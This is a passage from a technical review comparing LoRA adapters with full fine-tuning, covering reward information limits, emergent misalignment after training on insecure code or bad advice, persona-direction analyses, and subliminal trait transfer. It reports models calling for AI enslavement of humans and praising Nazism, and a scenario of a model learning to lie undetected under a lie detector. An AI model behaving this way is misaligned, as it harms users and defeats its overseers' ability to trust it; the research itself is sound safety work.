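When a grader gives a single right-or-wrong score at the end, training can extract at most one bit of information from each answer. Schulman restricts this claim to policy gradients and notes that other kinds of reinforcement learning could extract much more from each episode.

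Some common training methods give more feedback. With process rewards, a grader scores each step of the reasoning, so an answer with 20 steps can carry up to 20 times as much information. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own answer and a stronger model rates every token. At 1 bit per token, 320,000 answers of 1,000 tokens would again carry up to 320 million bits, nearly 60 times what a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B can store. The adapter may not need to store all of that, but an experimenter who trains this way can't use the one-bit argument to justify a rank-1 adapter and should estimate capacity as for supervised training.

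Graded scores raise the limit much less. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained models with rewards from AI judges that marked answers against a list of criteria. Full fine-tuning scored 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330 with three versions of the reward, while a rank-32 adapter on all attention and MLP matrices scored 0.295 with every one. The paper suggests that the adapter's capacity was the bottleneck. That is hard to believe, because a reward with 1,000 distinguishable levels carries at most 10 bits, and a rank-32 adapter on a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B has room for about 170 million bits, enough for the rewards from 17 million answers. An adapter trained with too low a learning rate would also score nearly the same with all three rewards.

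### Benchmarks in which rank 1 falls short

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Schulman's. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason from a larger model's answers, on about 17,400 mathematics problems. They compared full fine-tuning with more than 12 kinds of adapter and tested the trained models on six sets of problems. The second column of scores below is a plain average of their six reported test scores, which differs from their overall score.

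| Method | Overall score as published | Plain average of the six tests |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9 | 37.8 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 42.3 | 36.3 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| DoRA | 46.6 | 40.6 |
| VeRA | 40.7 | 34.9 |
| MiLoRA | 18.0 | 13.3 |
| PiSSA | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Yin and colleagues conclude from the published scores that reinforcement learning needs a minimum of trainable capacity. LoRA at rank 1 did not improve on the untrained model's score, and neither did VeRA, which fixes both thin matrices at random values and trains only vectors that rescale them. The score for IA³, which rescales activations, fell to 22.3. They recommend DoRA, which learns the size and direction of each column of a weight matrix separately.

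By plain average, even rank 32 gained nothing, so a lower limit on rank looks less certain. A likely reason is the learning rate. Yin and colleagues used 0.00001 for all methods, and when they varied it for LoRA they tried only lower values. If LoRA's best rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning, as Schulman found in reinforcement learning too, the same rate can't be best for both. Rank 16 also beat rank 32, so differences of a point or two are probably noise. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the gap between LoRA and DoRA nearly disappeared, with LoRA scoring 54.8 and DoRA 55.0.

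PiSSA and MiLoRA start their adapters from the strongest and weakest singular vectors of the original matrix, respectively, and their failures are too large to be noise. Yin and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mostly changes weights outside the strongest directions, while both variants end up pushing the changes into them. That may be right, but the learning rate may also have been too high, since PiSSA's best rate in supervised training can be ten times lower than plain LoRA's. Without a learning-rate sweep, a collapse at one shared rate is consistent with both explanations.

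Low ranks also fell behind in kalomaze's experiments in *RL Learning with LoRA*, a post about the open training library prime-rl. One experiment is a rare comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning over several turns of conversation. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to keep a list of names in alphabetical order while the user added new ones. Full fine-tuning finished slightly ahead, but rank 1 was close. On a harder task, putting shuffled sentences back in order, ranks 1 and 4 clearly trailed ranks 16 and 64 over 100 steps. The gaps between neighbouring ranks were larger still in long mathematical reasoning with a 7-billion-parameter model.

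Capacity again seems an unlikely cause. Even at the name-sorting runs' batch size of 4,096 answers per step, 100 steps would supply at most 410,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter on this model has about 2 million weights. The scaling is a more likely cause. kalomaze divided α by √r, where standard LoRA divides it by r. By Schulman's reasoning about Adam, this makes the first updates at rank 64 about eight times as large as those at rank 1, so the low ranks may simply have trained more slowly. The rank-1 reward was still rising at the end, and kalomaze suspects that low ranks might catch up in longer runs. List sorting also differs greatly from the work of an agent that uses tools for hours, so the multi-turn evidence is limited.

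### When a higher rank fails

A high rank can also go wrong. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained the same base model that Schulman had used, Qwen3-8B, on the 5,399 hardest problems in DeepMath. They kept α at 32 and used one learning rate for all ranks:

| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, per cent | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

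Rank-1 LoRA scored two points higher than full fine-tuning, which scored 77.3. The gap means little, since full fine-tuning averaged 73.2 over three seeds with a standard deviation of 7.6. But rank-1 LoRA didn't score lower, which supports Schulman against Yin and colleagues.

The collapse at rank 128 must come from the way training went rather than from a lack of capacity, because a rank-128 adapter can express every update that a rank-1 adapter can. Larger batches made the collapse worse. At rank 64, doubling the batch size cut accuracy from 73.1 to 8.7 per cent, and a second seed gave almost the same result. Because the amount of data was fixed, doubling the batch size also halved the number of steps. Schulman saw no such collapse. Kazakov and Javat attribute the disagreement to a combination of settings, including batch size, length of training and learning-rate schedule, and acknowledge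 that tuning each rank separately could move the point of collapse.

They also measured the effective rank of the updates, which was 4.7 at rank 8, 13.8 at rank 64 and 18.0 at rank 256. Raising the rank by a factor of 32 therefore increased the effective rank less than fourfold.

Two other results from the same study suggest that the success at rank 1 does not carry over to every model and task. Llama-3.1-8B and another 8-billion-parameter model, Apertus, stayed below 4 per cent on these problems with every adapter tested. Kazakov and Javat link this to the models' smaller amounts of pretraining data. The one-bit argument suggests a simpler reason, that models get almost no informative rewards when they almost never solve a problem. On logic puzzles, Qwen3-8B reached 11.8 per cent with a rank-8 adapter and 19.1 per cent with full fine-tuning. This comparison comes from a single run without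 a separate learning-rate sweep for each method, but it is a reason not to assume that the mathematics results hold for other tasks.

### Rank and drift

An adapter can earn the same reward as full fine-tuning and still end up nearer to the original model or further from it. Researchers usually measure this distance as the KL divergence between the trained policy π and the original one π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

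summed over possible answers y to a prompt x. It is zero if training has left the model's answers unchanged. Many training recipes subtract a multiple of it from the reward, as a penalty for drifting.

In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) asked whether a low rank could replace this penalty. They proved that the divergence in a one-layer model can't exceed μe^μ, where μ contains a factor of √r. This upper limit grows with rank, but the actual drift may not, and they offer the proof only as intuition for real models. They then ran GRPO for 300 steps on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Drift increased with rank in all three, and was roughly ten times larger at ranks of 64 and above than at 16 and below. Accuracy hardly changed; for Qwen2.5-3B without a penalty, accuracy on GSM8K stayed between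 75.6 and 77.6 per cent at every rank from 4 to 128.

Rottman and colleagues also compared a rank-16 adapter with full fine-tuning on Gemma-3-1B. The adapter drifted about a tenth as far as full fine-tuning, with or without the penalty. Without the penalty, full fine-tuning's reward fell to zero, while the adapter's stayed just below 4, about the same as with the penalty. The learning rate may explain some of this difference, since they kept their settings fixed and a rate that suits LoRA is usually too high for full fine-tuning. They used one seed and short runs, and describe the evidence as preliminary.

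If the result holds up, alignment experiments that use LoRA may show less off-target misbehaviour than full fine-tuning would at the same reward, because the adapter stays closer to the original model. Researchers could not detect this difference from the reward or the one-bit argument. In *Judging the Judges*, LoRA and full fine-tuning scored almost the same under one version of the reward, but across the comparison LoRA's answers were on average two to four times shorter.

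LoRA and full fine-tuning may also agree unusually easily in mathematics, because solving the problem is nearly the only way to earn the reward. In many alignment experiments, a model can earn the reward in several ways. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) used rank-256 adapters throughout and expected them to be representative of full fine-tuning, because LoRA's performance levels off at much lower ranks. That plateau is evidence about target performance, but the two methods could still reach the same reward in different ways. When training under a lie detector, for example, one might produce an honest model and the other a model that lies undetected.

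## Emergent misalignment under adapters and under full fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is by definition misaligned behaviour on inputs unrelated to the training data, so measuring it directly tests whether models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning behave alike on such inputs.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe finding the effect after they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 requests for help with code. Each answer was code with a security hole, with no comment or explanation. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of new coding requests. But it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. These answers included claims that AIs should enslave humans, advice to commit crimes and praise for Nazi ideology.

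Two control experiments narrow down the cause. Training on secure code for the same requests didn't produce the effect. Neither did training on the insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intent implied by the answers.

### How researchers score it

The standard test is a set of eight open-ended questions, also used by Drake and Eberstadt, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A judging model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to about 20 per cent for GPT-4o and reached about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1.

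Betley and colleagues divide the number of misaligned answers by the number of coherent ones. Drake and Eberstadt divide by all answers, so incoherent answers lower their rates. When they repeated the original recipe on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the programming version of the model, 6.6 per cent of coherent answers were misaligned, or 4.8 per cent of all answers. The original figure was 4.7 per cent of coherent answers. A rate of a few per cent is therefore normal for an open model with a rank-32 adapter, and small differences between papers may come from the scoring.

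### Full fine-tuning produces it too

Emergent misalignment also occurs under full fine-tuning, so it isn't an artefact of LoRA. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by fully fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and, separately, on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They used 44 questions and a stricter grader than Betley and colleagues, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable. In their own experiments, bad advice caused more misalignment than bad code. When they mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health examples were bad, while code needed 75 per cent.

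Turner and colleagues (2025) worked with open models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They released three datasets of harmful text, containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner's team made a 14-billion-parameter model give misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while staying 99 per cent coherent, and found that even a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix could produce emergent misalignment. Turner's team also produced it with full fine-tuning in models of up to 14 billion parameters, but used an adapter at 32 billion.

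Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in Appendix F of *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. Drake and Eberstadt, who describe the comparison without giving its figures, say that it used a 14-billion-parameter model and openly harmful text. It therefore doesn't show what happens with insecure code or in a larger model. Soligo and colleagues mainly argue that broad misalignment reaches a lower training loss than misbehaviour confined to one subject, so training finds it more easily. If they are right, we would expect any method that trains by gradient descent to produce broad misalignment.

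Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers. They point out that a reward contains far less information than a set of written answers, so broad misalignment must be easy to specify. A single rank-1 adapter can also produce the effect, which supports the same conclusion. If the model already has a misaligned mode, training may only have to activate it.

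These results show that full fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, but not whether it does so as readily as LoRA on the same data. Wang and colleagues, for instance, didn't train adapters for comparison.

### Insecure code on Qwen2.5-32B

Drake and Eberstadt held the data fixed and changed the method. They trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B for one pass on the original 6,000 insecure answers, and separately on the secure ones. Both methods used the same starting weights and the same plain-text prompt format. They then sampled at least 800 answers per model. These are the percentages of misaligned answers after training on insecure code, along with the difference from the secure-code control and its 95 per cent interval:

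| Model and method | Misaligned | Difference from secure-code control |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, LoRA rank 32 | 3.41 | +3.31 (0.84 to 6.28) |
| Instruction-tuned, full fine-tuning | 0.34 | +0.16 (−0.06 to 0.47) |
| Base, LoRA rank 32 | 1.84 | +1.41 (0.47 to 2.78) |
| Base, full fine-tuning | 0.06 | −0.03 (−0.28 to 0.16) |

LoRA produced emergent misalignment and full fine-tuning did not. The full fine-tuning result held in all four training seeds and across a grid of three learning rates (0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00005) and one to three passes through the data. Misalignment never exceeded 1.6 per cent of coherent prose answers in that grid.

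The fully fine-tuned models often answered in code, even when the question had nothing to do with code, which could have hidden misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt tested for this on the Coder model with a prompt that made it reason step by step. The share of prose answers rose from 26 to 88 per cent, and only 2 of the 114 coherent prose answers were misaligned.

They then varied the rank of the adapter:

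| Rank | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 93% |

The smallest adapter had the highest rate of misaligned answers, and the rate at rank 64 was close to that of full fine-tuning. If a larger adapter simply learned more of everything, we would expect the rate to rise with rank. With 800 answers per rank, sampling error at rank 1 is about one percentage point, too small to explain the nine-point drop.

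The peak at low rank appeared only in the largest model. On the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the rate stayed at or below about 2 per cent at every rank. An experimenter who compared the methods only on a 7-billion-parameter model, as many do to save memory, would have found no difference between them.

The contrast also depends on the data. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the same models on Turner and colleagues' bad medical advice, 21 per cent of the base model's answers and 22 per cent of the instruction-tuned model's were misaligned. Training on good medical advice gave about 1 per cent. Full fine-tuning therefore doesn't always prevent emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt didn't train an adapter on the medical data, but Turner and colleagues' results suggest that doing so would also have caused misalignment.

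### The persona direction

To find out what had changed inside the models, Drake and Eberstadt used an idea from Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a learned set, here of 2.1 million. They looked for features that became more active after training on bad data, then tested whether those features affected behaviour. The most influential one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from those of a misaligned model suppressed the misbehaviour.

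Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including bad ones. If a bad character makes the training answers more likely, fine-tuning strengthens that character, which then appears in unrelated conversations. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) supports this with results from four open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues induced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent by strengthening single features, and traced the influential features to web documents with recurring stories about villains and domination.

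Drake and Eberstadt use a simpler construction that needs no autoencoder. They average the activations on misaligned answers, subtract the average on aligned answers, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the persona direction P. They also measure the drift Δ, which is how far fine-tuning has moved the model's average activations on a fixed set of texts. The cosine

cos(Δ, P) = (Δ · P) / ‖Δ‖

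is positive if training moved the model towards the persona and negative if it moved the model away.

The cosine was +0.17 at rank 1, +0.11 at rank 32, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 under full fine-tuning. These values are far larger in magnitude than chance would produce, since two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014. But only a small share of the squared drift lies along P. That share is the square of the cosine, about 3 per cent at rank 1 and 1 per cent under full fine-tuning.

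The persona direction affects behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt extracted it from one model and added it to the activations of another that shared only its pretraining. Misaligned answers rose to 2.8 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent for a random direction. In the model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing the model's own persona direction reduced misalignment from 21 to 10 per cent.

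Drake and Eberstadt conclude from the change of sign that full fine-tuning isn't just LoRA with a very high rank. That may be true, but the sign is weaker evidence than it seems. Across four seeds, full fine-tuning gave an average cosine of −0.073 on insecure code and −0.065 on secure code. As they acknowledge, it moves this model away from the persona with either kind of code, so the movement can't be a response to the harmful data. LoRA's movement does differ between the two, since it was positive on insecure code and close to zero on secure code.

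The direction also came from adapter-trained models, because the models fully fine-tuned on code gave too few misaligned answers to compute one. Some of LoRA's positive score may therefore reflect that the direction and the drift came from the same model. Drake and Eberstadt also tested no rank above 64. The cosine was still falling there, so it might have turned negative at rank 256 or 1,024, although Shuttleworth and colleagues' finding that even full-rank adapters make simpler updates than full fine-tuning gives some reason to doubt this.

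### Reusing a trait or building a solution

Drake and Eberstadt attribute the contrast to how freely each method can change the model. Writing insecure code without being asked is a specific skill. On their account, full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn this skill separately, without changing the rest of the model's behaviour. A low-rank adapter has less freedom, so it strengthens a trait the model already has, the misaligned persona, which makes insecure code more likely but also affects every other topic. Bad medical advice is closer to this persona from the start, so even full fine-tuning strengthens the persona.

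If this account is right, moving towards the persona should reduce the training loss at first and stop helping once a dedicated solution exists. Drake and Eberstadt measured the slope of the loss as they shifted the model's activations along P. Before fine-tuning, the slope on insecure code was −0.52, so a shift towards the persona lowered the loss. After full fine-tuning, it was −0.004, almost flat. The slope along a random direction was about zero.

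However, the same measurement on secure code gave −0.37. About 70 per cent of the benefit therefore appears even when the training answers are harmless, and only about 30 per cent is specific to insecure code. The larger part may come from something as ordinary as the difference between writing code and talking to a user.

Drake and Eberstadt also checked whether full fine-tuning picks up the persona early and suppresses it later. They tested the model at eight points during training. At the first, after 11 steps, most answers were still prose and 6 of 800 were misaligned. The misalignment rate never rose above that. To look for a hidden movement towards the persona, they then kept only the strongest singular directions of the finished update, but the cosine was negative however many directions they kept.

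A third test changes the data instead of the method. Following earlier work on "inoculation prompting", Drake and Eberstadt told the model during LoRA training that the insecure code was part of a legitimate security exercise. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75 per cent to zero in the instruction-tuned model, and its movement towards the persona nearly disappeared. This agrees with the control by Betley and colleagues in which the user had asked for insecure code. A legitimate purpose can account for the insecure code without a bad character, so training is less likely to strengthen one.

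The evidence that full fine-tuning builds a dedicated solution is much weaker. If it did, the fully fine-tuned model should write insecure code far more often than the secure-code control. By Drake and Eberstadt's measure, it did so in 10.8 per cent of its answers at the end of training, compared with 9.7 per cent for the control. The averages over the seven checkpoints from step 20 onwards are 10.9 and 9.6 per cent. The insecure model's code did get lower security scores, 32 against 37 at the end, but that difference is small for a specialised new skill. The measure seems to come from answers to the same eight general questions, which don't ask for code, so it may not show how the model responds to a real coding request.

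This leaves open the less interesting possibility that full fine-tuning failed to produce emergent misalignment because the model learned little about writing insecure code. Ruling this out would require comparing the two methods at the same loss on the insecure answers, or at the same rate of insecure code on new coding requests. Drake and Eberstadt report neither comparison.

Even a rank-1 adapter on every layer can store thousands of short answers, so the "capacity" explanation has to be that a low-rank update makes a dedicated solution harder to find. That is plausible, but no one has measured it here.

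GPT-4o is the hardest case to explain because it became misaligned under full fine-tuning on insecure code, and the same training did not misalign Qwen2.5-32B. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code lies closer to the misaligned persona in GPT-4o than in Qwen, but they call this a hypothesis because nobody outside OpenAI can measure it. Without an independent measure of that distance, their explanation could fit either outcome for any new model.

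They do offer a substitute, the slope of the loss along P at the end of full fine-tuning. For four datasets on Qwen2.5-32B, it puts the misalignment rates in the right order:

| Training data | Size of slope | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

Four items fall into a given order by chance once in 24 tries, so this is suggestive. But measuring the slope requires a model that has finished training, and one could simply ask that model the eight questions. The slope also fails to track misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model, where training on bad medical advice produced about 24 per cent misaligned answers with a slope of only 0.013. Drake and Eberstadt treat this as a different, more direct route to misalignment. That explanation is hard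 to reconcile with their 32-billion-parameter results, where the direct route came with the steepest slope.

### Learning rates in the rank series

The adapters used a learning rate of 0.00001, and full fine-tuning used 0.00002. The learning rate for adapters is usually ten times that for full fine-tuning, so it should have been about 0.0002 here, twenty times the rate used.

The mismatch is smaller than this at rank 32, because Drake and Eberstadt, like kalomaze, used rank-stabilised LoRA, which scales the adapter by α/√r. With α = 64 and r = 32, that factor is 11.3. In Schulman's set-up, with α = 32, it would be 1. Early in training, the size of an update is roughly proportional to this factor times the learning rate, so their adapter behaves like one of Schulman's trained at a learning rate of about 0.00011. That is around half the recommended rate, which isn't unreasonable.

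The rank series has a more serious problem. Drake and Eberstadt say they varied only the rank, and they report no tuning of the learning rate at each rank. As in kalomaze's runs, the scaling makes the first updates at rank 64 about eight times as large as those at rank 1. In Schulman's terms, the learning rate rises from about 0.00002 at rank 1 to 0.00016 at rank 64. The low-rank adapters were more constrained and were also trained with smaller first updates, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

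It isn't obvious which way this would affect the result. An undertrained adapter normally stays close to the original model, which isn't misaligned. The rank-1 adapter gave the most misaligned answers and the fewest coherent ones, so training had clearly changed the model a good deal. But perhaps training strengthens the general trait first, and the rank-1 adapter wasn't trained hard enough to replace it with the narrow skill. A simple test would be to train a rank-64 adapter at an eighth of the learning rate. If it gave as many misaligned answers as the rank-1 adapter, rank would not be the cause.

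Poor tuning is much less likely to explain why full fine-tuning produced no misalignment, since none appeared across a fivefold range of learning rates that included the adapters' own. It is unclear whether a better-tuned rank-32 adapter would still differ from full fine-tuning or would lose its misalignment, as the rank-64 adapter nearly did.

Drake and Eberstadt's settings are common in this literature. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses the same rank, α, scaling and learning rate on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with a single seed. So the contrast would still apply to adapters as alignment researchers often train them, even if better tuning removed it.

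Results also vary by seed, and the rank series used only one seed per rank. Drake and Eberstadt's figures for a rank-32 adapter on the instruction-tuned model range from 3.4 to 5.1 per cent across experiments, a large spread compared with the drop from 7.4 per cent at rank 8 to 5.1 at rank 32. They also had to exclude one seed from the experiment that moved the persona direction between models, because only one of its 251 coherent prose answers was misaligned. At least one adapter run therefore produced misaligned answers about as rarely as full fine-tuning did. The two methods still differ on average, but a researcher who trained only one model with each might have seen no difference.

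### Questions, answer length and other surface features

The eight questions may also detect misalignment from some training data better than from others. Betley and colleagues found that misalignment increases when a question resembles the training data. Asking for the answer in a Python template raised the rate in every model they had trained on insecure code, including models that had shown no misalignment on the original questions. Drake and Eberstadt did the opposite and tried to get more prose out of their fully fine-tuned models. They report no test with a code-like template, so these models may be misaligned only when the conversation looks like programming. That would be a narrower fault than the adapter's, but the 0.3 per cent rate would understate it.

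Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used adapters on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to study how misalignment spreads across subjects and tasks. They crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), trained a model on harmful answers from each combination, and tested it on all the others. Misalignment spread more easily to a new subject than to a new task. But training on bad advice carried over strongly to tutoring, which also involves telling a user what to do.

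Most of the eight standard questions ask for ideas, opinions or advice, so a model trained on bad medical advice is more likely to show misalignment on them than one trained on insecure code. This could explain part of the gap under full fine-tuning, between 22 per cent for medical advice and almost nothing for code, without appealing to capacity. It can't explain why an adapter trained on the same code did become misaligned.

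Answer length can also distort results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe financial advice, then on the risky advice again. They used two set-ups, a single rank-1 adapter and rank-32 adapters on all the target modules. Both became misaligned in the first phase, appeared to recover after about 40 safe examples, and then appeared to resist the second round of risky advice.

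The apparent immunity was mostly due to length. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the recovered model again. This is a reason to be cautious about other reports of quick recovery, such as Wang and colleagues' finding that 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated GPT-4o's misalignment. Differences in length are less of a concern in Drake and Eberstadt's comparison of methods, because it used exactly the same training answers for both, but their comparison of code with medical advice has no such safeguard.

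Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden change of direction in the adapter's weights, which Turner and colleagues had reported as a sign that misalignment was beginning. They saw one in the first phase but not in the later ones, although the model's behaviour changed in those phases too. Because the signal was inconsistent within one adapter, it is unlikely to be a reliable guide to full fine-tuning.

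Their results show that both rank-1 and rank-32 adapters trained on harmful text can misalign a 14-billion-parameter model. They don't show how rank affects emergent misalignment, because the rank-1 adapter also had four times the α and twice the learning rate of the rank-32 adapters, and covered far fewer matrices. Insecure code had almost no effect on Drake and Eberstadt's 14-billion-parameter model at any rank, so the training data seems to matter at least as much as the adapter.

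### Defences developed on adapters

Experimenters also use adapters to develop defences, where a wrong assumption about the method could do harm. Drake and Eberstadt trained a rank-32 adapter on insecure code while removing the persona direction from the activations at every step. After they restored the direction, 2.0 per cent of the adapter's coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1 per cent when they had removed a random direction instead. The adapter still wrote insecure code almost as often. This suggests that blocking the persona during training is a sensible precaution.

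They then tried something similar with full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice. Steering the activations away from the persona during training raised misalignment from 24 to 50 per cent, averaged over three seeds. Steering along random directions left it at or below its usual level. Drake and Eberstadt think that the optimizer overcompensated for the steering by strengthening the persona in the weights, and that this extra strength remained once the steering stopped.

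These two experiments differ in training method, data, model size and the form of the intervention, so we can't attribute the reversal to full fine-tuning alone. Still, a developer who had tested the defence only on adapters trained on insecure code would have had no warning of the reversal.

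## Subliminal learning and the claim that it is a LoRA artifact

In subliminal learning, one model picks up a trait from another by training on data that show no sign of the trait. It is an extreme case of off-target behaviour, because the training task can be as unrelated to the trait as continuing a list of numbers. In 2026 researchers disputed whether it happens only because experimenters train LoRA adapters rather than all the weights.

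Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. They used a system prompt to tell a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, such as owls, and then had it continue short lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student was a copy of the same base model and never saw the system prompt, but when asked for its favourite animal, it named owls far more often than before fine-tuning. The effect was much weaker or absent when the teacher and student had different base models.

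Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning most consistently in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so outsiders can't tell whether those results came from LoRA adapters. For the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they used rank-8 LoRA adapters, and only four animal preferences transferred (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix).

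### The inverted U

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the LoRA rank. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B, and put adapters on the attention and MLP matrices. They trained each student on 10,000 lists and repeated most experiments with six sets of lists from different random seeds. They asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each, and counted the answers that contained the animal's name.

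When a preference for an animal transferred, the effect was usually weak at low ranks, strong in the middle and weak again at high ranks. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and the preference for dolphins never transferred. Full fine-tuning didn't transfer any of these preferences. These are the results for wolves, in per cent, for students trained and tested with two versions of Qwen's default system prompt, one naming the model as Qwen and the other as Claude. Nief and colleagues give the untrained model's rate as 8.9 per cent.

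| Rank | "Qwen" prompt | "Claude" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 38.9 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 9.1 | 51.5 |
| 8 | 20.8 | 65.6 |
| 16 | 22.0 | 75.8 |
| 32 | 50.4 | 74.4 |
| 64 | 46.3 | 67.2 |
| 128 | 37.1 | 56.5 |
| 256 | 22.0 | 42.1 |
| 512 | 10.3 | 14.4 |

The trait also depended on the student seeing the same system prompt in training and testing. A rank-8 student trained with a ChatGPT prompt named wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers under that prompt, and in 0.9 per cent under the Qwen prompt. In students trained with the Qwen prompt, switching on the adapter only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is fragile and results from LoRA's settings and the training context.

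Their data give some reason to doubt that rank alone causes the inverted U. For wolves, the peak was at rank 32 with the Qwen prompt, 16 with the Claude prompt and 8 with the ChatGPT prompt. Changing a name in the prompt may change how quickly an adapter learns, but it doesn't change what an adapter of a given rank can express. A low-rank adapter that learned too slowly would look like one that couldn't learn the trait.

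### A direction that carries the trait

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-3-7B, and called subliminal learning a low-rank phenomenon. Its main contribution is an explanation of how training on numbers can give a model a preference for cats.

A steering vector is a direction that one adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Blank and colleagues compared the teacher's activations h on the same prompts x with and without the instruction about the animal, and took the average difference:

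v_teacher = average of [h(x with the trait prompt) − h(x with a neutral prompt)].

They then measured v_student, the average shift that fine-tuning caused in the student, and found that it pointed in a similar direction to v_teacher. Adding either vector to the original model made it favour the animal. When they removed v_teacher while the teacher was writing its lists, the students trained on those lists developed almost no preference for the animal.

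On this account, the vector makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it picks, in a way specific to that model. The student learns the same vector because it helps predict the numbers, and so it acquires the liking for cats too. Another base model represents cats differently, so training on the same numbers doesn't teach it the same vector.

This also suggests why low-rank adapters learn the trait so easily. A rank-1 adapter adds a multiple of one fixed direction to a matrix's output, and if that multiple is roughly the same for every input, the adapter acts as a steering vector. Full fine-tuning can do this too, but it can also change the weights in thousands of other directions that help fit the numbers.

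Blank and colleagues found that full fine-tuning sometimes copied a teacher's steering vector, but more weakly and less consistently than LoRA did. Full fine-tuning might therefore produce a visible trait in other settings.

### Retuning each rank

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the comparison on lists that Blank and colleagues had released. They reproduced the inverted U when they used the same learning rate for every rank, the one Nief and colleagues had used. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, rank 1 transferred the trait most strongly, and the effect fell steadily as the rank rose. They saw the same decline for cats, owls, dogs and dolphins, although the dolphin trait had never transferred in the earlier experiments.

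The reason is the scaling factor α/r, which Feng and colleagues kept at 1 by setting α equal to the rank. By Chen and colleagues' rule, the best learning rate then halves each time the rank quadruples, so it is 16 times higher at rank 1 than at rank 256. With the same learning rate at every rank, the lowest ranks barely moved towards the trait.

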